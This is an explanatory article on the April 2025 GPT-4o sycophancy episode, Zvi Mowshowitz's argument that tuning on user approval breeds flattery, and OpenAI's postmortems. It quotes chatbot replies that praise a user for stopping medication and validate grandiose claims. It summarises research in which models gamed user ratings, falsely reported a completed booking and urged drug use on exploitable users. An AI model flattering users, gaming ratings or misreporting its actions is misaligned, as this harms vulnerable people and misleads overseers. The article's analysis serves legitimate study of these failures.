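# Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant" and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

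## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they typed, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after it had reached everyone. AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In a widely read post, "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant", the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model's sycophancy was the predictable result of tuning a model on users' immediate approval.

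ChatGPT is an app and website where people exchange messages with a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. OpenAI added GPT-4o to the app in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a single neural network that takes in text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. A year later, users could choose from half a dozen other models (VentureBeat, 2025), but GPT-4o was still the default, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for The New York Times. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A change in the default model's manner therefore reached an enormous number of people within a day or two, most of whom had not asked for it.

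### How a chatbot gets its manner

After its first and longest stage of training, a model only predicts text. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second and longer post, describes the steps. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

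Each such score is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several. It scores answers for whether they are correct, helpful and safe, for whether they fit the company's own rules of conduct, and for whether users like them. How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks about a poor business plan. A blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked; a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80 per cent of the weight, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If it carries 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60. Neither answer has changed, and nobody has told the model to flatter. (The April update did add a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.)

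The model stores what it learns this way in its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. To change them, a company has to retrain the model or swap in a different set. The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. OpenAI can rewrite it in an evening without retraining, and the new wording then steers the tendencies already in the weights.

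OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes the version in force that April, which states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". According to the same passage, when a user asks for criticism, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, but the company still has to train its models to meet them, and that training can fail.

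Before a full release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. To compare their reactions, the company looks at ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The April update did well on this test, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

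### From release to rollback

Users had complained about ChatGPT's flattery before the April update. On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released an earlier revision of GPT-4o, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". On 18 April a user wrote on X that ChatGPT was suddenly "the biggest suckup I've ever met", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). Four days later, Crouse (2025) blamed the March revision in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* and pointed to Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. People in those threads described a relentlessly chipper assistant that would not push back on their worst ideas. According to Crouse, OpenAI staff had said as early as February that they wanted to rid ChatGPT of "empty praise".

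The April update then made things worse. According to OpenAI, the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The release notes for 25 April mention better timing in when ChatGPT saves memories about a user, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how it responds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the release came without benchmark scores because the gains were hard to quantify, and quoted Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, calling the new model "super engaging". The same day, Altman conceded on X that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (slang for heavy flattery) and promised a fix.

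OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the model. On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", but added that parts of it were very good. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began rolling the model back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Nolan reports, Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation that Tuesday and its second on Friday 2 May.

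Several press accounts get these steps wrong. PC Gamer (2025) says OpenAI rolled the model back "just 48 hours after release", and Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* says Altman rescinded the update two days after 25 April. On that day, Sunday 27 April, Altman admitted the fault, but OpenAI changed only the prompt. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) dates the Sunday admission to a Friday, perhaps confusing it with the earlier remark about glazing. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the episode lasted about three and a half days, which roughly fits OpenAI's dates. A paying user who got the update early in the rollout and lost it late in the rollback could have had it for nearly five days.

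Sources also disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on their newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that it was the late March revision, known inside OpenAI as GG (the withdrawn update was HH). Their account is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its release notes list two further revisions between November and April, the later of them in March. So the "more balanced" model that users got back was one they had already called a suck-up, and one of the two that Altman had just complained about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose the March gains in mathematics,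 science and coding.

### What users posted

Most of what the public knows about how the updated model talked to users comes from screenshots on X and Reddit. In the most famous one, a Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a joke plan to sell, literally, "shit on a stick". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the reply at length on his blog. ChatGPT called the idea "not just smart — it's genius" and said the user had shown "an incredible instinct" in planning it. According to the title of the Reddit post, the chatbot also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

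Other replies were more troubling. On 28 April the X account @AISafetyMemes, a frequent critic of AI companies, posted a message whose writer said they had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. In the text VentureBeat printed, ChatGPT answered "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." CNN (2025) reported a similar but separate case in which a user announced that they had stopped their "meds" and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Nolan and The Verge both described another screenshot from X, in which someone claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and GPT-4o responded, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big".

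CNN also described a parody of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The user claimed to have saved a toaster by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had valued the toaster more than the animals, and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing."

*New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman*, by Gaby Del Valle of the technology news site The Verge, recounts the medication exchange and reports that GPT-4o gave a more measured answer when a Verge editor typed in the same text. The screenshot may still be genuine, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and can reply differently to the same prompt. Replies also depend on earlier messages in the conversation, which a screenshot can crop out, and on the user's custom instructions and whatever ChatGPT remembers about that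 user. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the editor tried the text after Sunday night, the softened system prompt was already in place and may also have affected the answer.

A genuine screenshot shows that the model gave a certain answer at least once, under conditions the reader cannot fully see. To find out how often it did so, and whether the previous version would have done better, someone would have had to put the same prompts to both versions many times and count the results. People also shared the most outrageous replies, and some had set out to provoke them. VentureBeat calls the radio-signals message "an example prompt", which suggests a test rather than a patient in crisis. CNN's own check after the rollback has the same weakness. Its reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that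 no evidence supports any human being a deity. This was a single reply, and she had asked a question, whereas the user on X had made a declaration.

There is also evidence of the general tendency beyond the screenshots. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, noticed it in ordinary work, when she asked for comments on an outline and ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI, which could see far more conversations than any journalist and had reason to play the matter down, wrote that the update was "noticeably more sycophantic". It said that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI has given no figure for how many conversations went wrong in these ways, so the medication replies are best read as proof only that such answers were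 possible.

### The line in the system prompt

For a few days, people shared a much simpler explanation, that one bad sentence in the system prompt had caused all the sycophancy. It began with OpenAI's McLaughlin, who wrote on X on Monday 28 April that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal both, and Willison published a comparison. The new prompt replaced the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe" with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

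Willison at first wrote that the old prompt had "caused the sycophancy". On 30 April he still held that theory, and acknowledged that he did so because he had seen no denial. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

"Confirmed" is a little strong if it refers to OpenAI's post of 2 May, which does not mention the phrase. The post traces the behaviour to changes in training and describes the new prompt as a way to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" while the company prepared the rollback. That account is enough to correct the story. Lambert, who writes about how companies train these models, said that OpenAI had shipped new weights and not just a new prompt. The observers' point about dates is also evidence against the theory, since an instruction that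 was there all along cannot by itself explain why the model changed in late April. The instruction may still have made things worse by encouraging a model that already tended to agree with users to do so even more. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the new weights without it.

Whether the flattery came from the system prompt or from training affects how hard it is to fix. If a sentence in the prompt had caused it, OpenAI could have fixed it by deleting that sentence. The Decoder (2025) reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued during the rollback that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights and prompting alone will not reverse it. OpenAI's actions are consistent with his view, since it changed the prompt on Sunday night but still withdrew the model on Monday.

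## What Mowshowitz argued

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional Magic: The Gathering player, writes long commentaries on AI news for his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He published "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant" on 28 April 2025, the day OpenAI began the rollback. OpenAI had not yet given an explanation, so he had to infer the cause from the ChatGPT replies users were posting and from what outsiders knew about how the company chooses its models.

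### From user tests to flattery

Mowshowitz's argument begins with how OpenAI picks a personality, which is by trying different versions on its users and keeping the ones they react to best. In his May follow-up, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), he remarked that OpenAI still asked him from time to time whether he liked the personality he was talking to.

People give these reactions before they have acted on the answer. A writer who gets two opinions of a short story knows immediately which is nicer to read, but may need a year of rejections to learn which was right. Praise therefore scores higher in the test than it should, and the version that praises a little more tends to win.

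One such win would hardly matter, but several could compound. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and an A/B test compares a new version with the one it would replace, not with the original. If every update made the model 10 per cent more flattering (an invented figure), five would make it 61 per cent more flattering, though none of the five tests would have shown a large change. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending or noticing it.

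The result also breaks the Model Spec, in which OpenAI tells its models not to flatter. This makes the complaint about control as well as manners, because OpenAI's way of choosing models produced behavior that it had said in writing it did not want. Semafor quoted Mowshowitz as writing that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and that this put everyone on a path to "increasingly misaligned models", meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intended. Semafor does not name the post, but it presents his words as a warning about a fault that OpenAI "may patch", which fits his argument in April.

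The charge about engagement differs slightly from the one about approval. A company measures engagement by how often people come back and how long they stay, and approval by what they rate highly. Plenty of people spend hours on apps they would rate poorly, and a user who gets a good answer in one message may close the window. Both measures count in OpenAI's A/B tests, so either could have favoured the flattering version. In April nobody outside the company could tell which had more influence, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because flattery plausibly raises both.

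If the selection process is at fault, OpenAI can tone down the current model's flattery, but the next few versions will drift back towards it unless the company changes how it chooses them. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar point to Goldman that week, saying that there was no quick fix and that companies would have to change how they train models to get rid of sycophancy.

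Finally, Mowshowitz thought it was lucky that the April model was so crude that people laughed at it. According to Semafor, he warned that "we will not stay so fortunate in the future", when models are smarter. The reasoning is that users penalize only the flattery they notice. A model that calls every idea genius will lose votes once people are sick of it. A more capable one might find mild fault with the user's second paragraph and then agree with everything important, and the same user would rate it as refreshingly honest. Each round of patching and testing would then remove the obvious flattery and leave the rest. This is the most worrying part of the argument and also the hardest to check, since complaints would fall whether the flattery had stopped or had only become harder to spot. Telling the two apart would require a measure that doesn't rely on users' opinions of the answer, such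 as whether the advice turned out to be good.

### Median and mean

In the May follow-up, Mowshowitz wrote that user feedback goes wrong wherever "the median and mean outcomes are optimized at very different points". The median reflects the user in the middle of the range, while the mean counts everyone's gains and losses, including the very large ones, so a company can please the median user and still do harm on balance.

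In an invented example, ten people ask for advice, and the model can give all of them either a flattering reply or a frank one. The flattering reply is worth +1 to nine of them, who enjoy it and are not harmed, and −20 to the tenth, who acts on it and loses their savings. The frank reply is worth +0.5 to everyone.

| | Nine users | Tenth user | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | +1 each | −20 | +1 | −1.1 |
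| Frank reply | +0.5 each | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In a side-by-side vote, flattery wins nine comparisons out of ten even though it leaves the group worse off, because the vote shows which answer each user preferred but not how much the tenth user loses. Flattery could well win all ten, since the tenth user votes before losing their savings and has just heard that their plan is brilliant.

How misleading thumbs ratings are depends on who gives them and when. If all ten users rated honestly and with hindsight, giving a thumbs-up to any reply that did them some good, the frank reply would get ten and the flattering one nine. But most people never press the buttons. If only those who feel strongly do, say at +0.8 or above, or -0.8 or below, the flattering reply gets nine thumbs up and one down, and the frank reply gets no ratings.

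The argument assumes that the harm from flattery is frequent and severe enough to outweigh its benefits. If the tenth user in the example lost 4 instead of 20, the two replies would have the same mean, and with any smaller loss flattery would be better on average. If only one user in a thousand came to harm, the loss would have to exceed 499 for frankness to have the higher mean. The medication replies made large losses easy to imagine, but neither Mowshowitz nor anyone else in April 2025 had data on how often flattery seriously harms people or how badly.

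Mowshowitz also expected user feedback to cause problems other than sycophancy, and to push models towards things that people "wouldn't endorse on reflection". Medical reassurance would be a natural example. Almost everyone who asks about a headache has nothing serious, so a soothing answer pleases nearly all of them but fails the rare person who needs a scan.

### How predictable it was

Mowshowitz wrote after the complaints had begun, when it was easy to call the outcome predictable. Earlier research is a fairer test of whether it was, and there was quite a lot of it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the word "sycophant" in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* for a hypothetical system that learns to seek its trainers' short-term approval, whatever they really want.

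Perez, Ringer, Lukošiūtė and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested real models for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave a model a short biography in which a made-up user revealed their opinions, followed by a multiple-choice question from that user about politics, philosophy or AI research. They counted a model as sycophantic if its answer changed to suit the biography. The largest models they tested, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view on more than 90 per cent of the philosophy and AI questions, and smaller models did so less often.

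This result supports only part of Mowshowitz's case. The large models were about as sycophantic before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as they were after it. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn sycophancy from internet text, where people often talk to others who agree with them. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found that their models grew more sycophantic with size, and also when trained, without any human ratings, to follow instructions. The models even agreed with sums they had correctly marked as wrong when the user claimed to believe them. So user approval is one of several sources of sycophancy, and a company that discarded all thumbs-up ratings would still have some of it to deal with.

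Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), also mostly at Anthropic, studied the role of human approval in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found "consistent patterns" of giving way to users, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes the paper. When a user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. To find out why, the researchers analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers in which human raters had chosen the one they liked better. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer they chose.

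They then tested a preference model, a program that companies train on such choices to score new answers in place of people. They had it compare a sycophantic reply with a truthful one for each of 266 common misconceptions. The sycophantic reply won 95 per cent of the time against a truthful reply that merely corrected the user. It usually lost to one that also explained the mistake, but still won 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions, where the user is least able to see what is wrong. These results bear on Mowshowitz's second step, because they show that immediate reactions favour flattery over a bare contradiction, but that a well-explained correction can often beat it.

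The closest thing to a forecast was *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which appeared about six months before the update. Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues trained fairly small models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The models learned to game the ratings. One posing as a booking assistant told users it had made their reservation when the system had returned an error, and one posing as a therapist urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward such behaviour, a model learned to pick them out and treat the rest normally.

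That is a harsher version of the tenth user in the example above, because here the average user gets good answers. Williams and colleagues also tried to repair the training by mixing in safety examples and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These repairs sometimes helped and sometimes produced subtler manipulation, which is what Mowshowitz expected of patches. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change. However, the users were artificial, and the researchers had designed them to be easy to exploit. The experiment shows that training on ratings can lead to this behaviour, but not how much of it to expect when the ratings come from hundreds of millions of real people.

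By April 2025, an informed reader could have predicted that relying more on users' approval would make the model flatter them more, but not, from published studies, that this update would be bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw it. The research also fits training on ratings better than it fits A/B testing, the mechanism Mowshowitz's argument starts with. An A/B test selects among a handful of finished versions, whereas a reward signal adjusts the model at every step of training and can change it much more. OpenAI did not disclose until May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

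### Other explanations at the time

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper compared the update to New Coke in her Future Perfect newsletter piece, *When an AI tells you you’re perfect*. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with a sweeter one that had won blind taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, then brought the old one back 79 days later after a public outcry. People who enjoy a sip of a sweeter drink may not enjoy a whole can. Piper guessed that flattering answers had likewise won side-by-side tests, and that users came to hate flattery once they got it in every reply. She also recalled the complaints about the late March update, which fit her comparison and Mowshowitz's account of repeated selection equally well.

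The New Coke comparison and Mowshowitz's forecast are consistent about the test but differ on what happens afterwards. New Coke's customers noticed the change, complained and got the old drink back within three months. If flattery works the same way, a company that over-flatters its users will lose them, and its own interest will lead it to correct the fault. Mowshowitz's forecast is that this won't happen when people don't notice the flattery. The April episode can't settle the question, because that flattery was extremely noticeable.

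Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive who doubted that prompting could fix the model, thought the flattery was deliberate. His account appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*. He wrote on X that when ChatGPT's memory feature was new, the plan was to let users see and edit the profiles the system had compiled about them. Users angrily denied lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden, and "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" followed. Parakhin said he had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which "triggered me something awful". He added that keeping a second, blunter model for people who wanted one would be too expensive.

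If he is right, people inside the industry saw that users could not bear criticism and deliberately trained the models to avoid it, rather than arriving at a flattering ChatGPT by accident through a series of tests. The anecdote is believable, and he was close to such decisions, but it is one man's recollection. The team in it was his own, so he may have been describing work at Microsoft as much as at OpenAI. OpenAI had introduced memory in 2024, more than a year before the update, so resentment of the profiles could help explain why ChatGPT already tended to flatter, but not why the flattery suddenly got so much worse in the last week of April.

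Public leaderboards were another suspected cause of the flattery. On the best known, LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and AI companies advertise a high place. Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (2025), named these contests as one of the pressures towards flattery. (A "dark pattern" is an interface design that steers people into doing what they would not otherwise choose.) In March, LMArena had announced that month's revision of GPT-4o had climbed to second place. Earlier in April, Meta had been criticised for entering a chatty version of Llama 4 that it had not released to the public.

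Leaderboards add the motive of beating other companies, which Mowshowitz's account doesn't need. Otherwise the mechanism is the same, with visitors to a website voting instead of ChatGPT's own users. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI tuned the April update for LMArena, and it released the update without any benchmark scores. Lambert, who discussed the backlash against LMArena in the same article as the sycophancy, was impatient with critics who wanted a simple culprit and, in his view, refused to see how "messy and crucial" RLHF is. That is a fair objection to any reading of Mowshowitz on which OpenAI should just stop listening to its users. Training on people's preferences is a large part of what makes a chatbot pleasant and useful to talk to, and a company that stopped doing it would need another way to learn what people want.

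Willison had blamed the system prompt but later withdrew that explanation. The choice among the other explanations depends partly on how ordinary users felt. Goedecke pointed out that most of the complaints came from people on Twitter, many of them software developers, who want a tool that finds bugs without complimenting them. They may not resemble the people who use ChatGPT for company or advice, which is a problem for nearly all of these explanations. Even a Reddit complaint with 5,000 upvotes would represent one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

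The best evidence about users who didn't complain is OpenAI's own A/B test, in which users liked the new version. If most of them kept liking it, the comparison with New Coke fails, because the revolt was limited to a loud group whom OpenAI's staff happened to read. Mowshowitz's argument would be stronger, since he holds that most users will prefer flattery and that their preference is a poor guide to whether it does them good. But the test can't show whether those users would have tired of the praise after a month, and OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could find out.

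## OpenAI's two explanations and Mowshowitz's reply

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, the day after it began the rollback. It wrote that it had tried to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, ChatGPT gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI thus conceded the core of Mowshowitz's argument from the day before, that people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to what serves them. But it did not explain how it had used the feedback in training, which tests the model had passed or why it had approved the update. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz called it "paper thin".

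OpenAI answered many of those questions in its post of 2 May, which explained how it trains an update, which checks it runs before a launch, what those checks showed in April and why it went ahead anyway. Willison compared the post to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best public accounts of how an AI company decides to release a model.

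### The checks before launch

OpenAI builds each update from many small changes to training. Engineers test the changes separately, merge them into one model and then run four kinds of checks on it.

Offline evaluations test the model on a fixed set of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In April the results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

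In the vibe checks, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the model and judge how it behaves. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the April model, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI says the testers who found the model slightly off were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. They deal mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, but also cover the model's answers on topics like suicide and health. OpenAI gave no results for the April model, but presumably it passed. A flattering model mainly endangers well-meaning users, a harm these tests were not built to catch. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

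The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also measured. If those ratings favour flattery, that bias would have made the model more flattering and also helped it pass the test.

OpenAI had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. It launched because of the "positive signals" from users, and on 2 May it called that decision "the wrong call".

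Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B testing, users preferred the answers from one of these, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that April, how often people returned had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. So Mowshowitz had guessed well in April about how OpenAI chooses among versions, and both approval and engagement favoured the flattering one.

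The newspaper's sources also describe a clearer warning than OpenAI did. A member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, said that HH had felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, though both could be true if staff complained about flattery in the channel but never recorded it as a formal finding. Still, three employees gave the same account, and OpenAI, writing days after an embarrassment, had reason to make the warning sound vague. The people who approved HH probably had access to a warning that specifically mentioned sycophancy.

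The order of the tests differs too. OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries place it afterwards. If they are right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test.

Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements, most of them favourable, and says that models often feel slightly strange. Researchers build careers on improving measurable scores, so overruling the scores on a hunch "feels risky". He also rejects the idea that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Staff who train model behaviour at several AI companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". The reporting on return rates complicates this but doesn't refute it, because the people who shape a model's personality may not be the ones who choose which version to launch. No one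 has produced evidence that OpenAI intended the flattery.

### How the reward signals shifted

OpenAI hedged its explanation of the training. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

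An invented example shows how a signal can lose its hold without anyone removing it. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.55 on thumbs. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.85. The total reward depends on how much weight the thumbs carry:

| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 30% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 40% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.725 |

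Engineers could raise the weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to just under 40 per cent, and the frank reply would still get the higher reward. Just above 40 per cent, training would start to favour flattery.

The example also shows why testing each change separately can miss the problem. Suppose one change gives thumbs ratings 25 per cent of the weight, and another gives 20 per cent to a different signal that scores the two replies the same way. Under either change alone, the frank reply scores comfortably higher. With both changes, the primary signal has only 55 per cent of the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, by about 0.71 to 0.69. OpenAI has not published its weights or explained how memory and fresher data affected the rewards, so this is only one way its account could be true.

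Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may shape a model more than their nominal weight suggests, because a model learns some things more easily than others. Adding a compliment, for example, is easier than solving a harder equation. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, and used its predictions as the reward. He thinks this reward "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against", meaning that GPT-4o learned to raise the predicted score without giving better answers.

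Lambert also cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A stranger asked to rate the feedback on someone's novel has no stake in hearing that the book is brilliant.

### Whether the thumbs signal was new

The two posts seem inconsistent about whether training on thumbs feedback was new. In April OpenAI described this feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to apply the Model Spec, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback in this update. In May it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data. Mowshowitz and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher he quotes, both took this to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward. Willison was surprised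 that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

OpenAI had already used feedback from ChatGPT users to train GPT-4, which it said incorporated more human feedback, "including feedback submitted by ChatGPT users" (OpenAI, 2023). But engineers can use feedback in training in several ways. They can use a thumbs-down to find bad answers and have someone write better ones, or they can reward the model directly for answers likely to get a thumbs-up. The posts are consistent with each other if OpenAI had long used something like the first method and began using the second in April 2025, or if it already had a reward based on thumbs and added another.

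The newspaper's account doesn't settle whether the thumbs signal was new. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI concluded they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges users liked, which could mean that OpenAI added a new signal or gave too much weight to an existing one. The more natural reading is that the signal was new, but Mowshowitz stated this as fact when OpenAI had not quite said so. If he is right, OpenAI could undo much of the damage by dropping the signal. If thumbs ratings had been used to train earlier versions too, they may also have contributed to the flattery in the March version, which OpenAI restored.

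### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz published *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* within days of OpenAI's May post. He went through the company's commitments one by one. He thanked it for its candour and called the disclosures and changes "far better than nothing", but thought the lessons it drew were too narrow.

| OpenAI's commitment, 2 May | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|
| Treat faults of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good | Stunned that this was not already the rule; expert testers should have a veto |
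| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test for sycophancy | Asks about all the other faults for which no test exists |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | Wants a test for every rule that a model might break |
| Give more weight to vibe checks and other hands-on testing | Hopes so, "given how little they valued them before" |
| In some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | Reasonable, but an alpha is in effect a release and needs the same care |
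| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Good; unexplained changes every two months were "maddening" |

Mowshowitz's veto goes further than OpenAI's promise. Under OpenAI's new rule, managers may block a launch because of the experts' doubts, but they still decide how much those doubts count. Mowshowitz would make anyone who wants to launch persuade the experts first, or at least find out why the model feels wrong to them. A veto would sometimes delay a good model, and OpenAI has not published how often its vibe checks raise false alarms. Mowshowitz still has the stronger argument, because delaying an update to an existing chatbot does little harm when people can keep using the version they have.

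Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was glad that the company had plainly admitted having no launch tests for sycophancy, and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Spec. Mowshowitz wanted staff to go beyond the Spec and list failures they had not yet seen, because he thought OpenAI habitually tested for particular problems and missed the rest.

Mowshowitz's most serious complaint was that he could find no statement that OpenAI would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessing models. OpenAI had promised in April to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but in May it still called the ratings "often useful". Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

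Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, gave the fullest argument for a ban. He wrote on X that a model in reinforcement learning looks for shortcuts to its reward. In training on mathematics problems, the shortcut may be an answer that is technically correct but doesn't hold up, which he regarded as tolerable. But he argued that a model rewarded for users' reactions learns to manipulate the users as its shortcut.

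This is a strong argument against using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Mowshowitz would keep them only for assessment, but as he himself objected in April, a company that launches whichever version gets the best ratings still selects for flattery, though more slowly.

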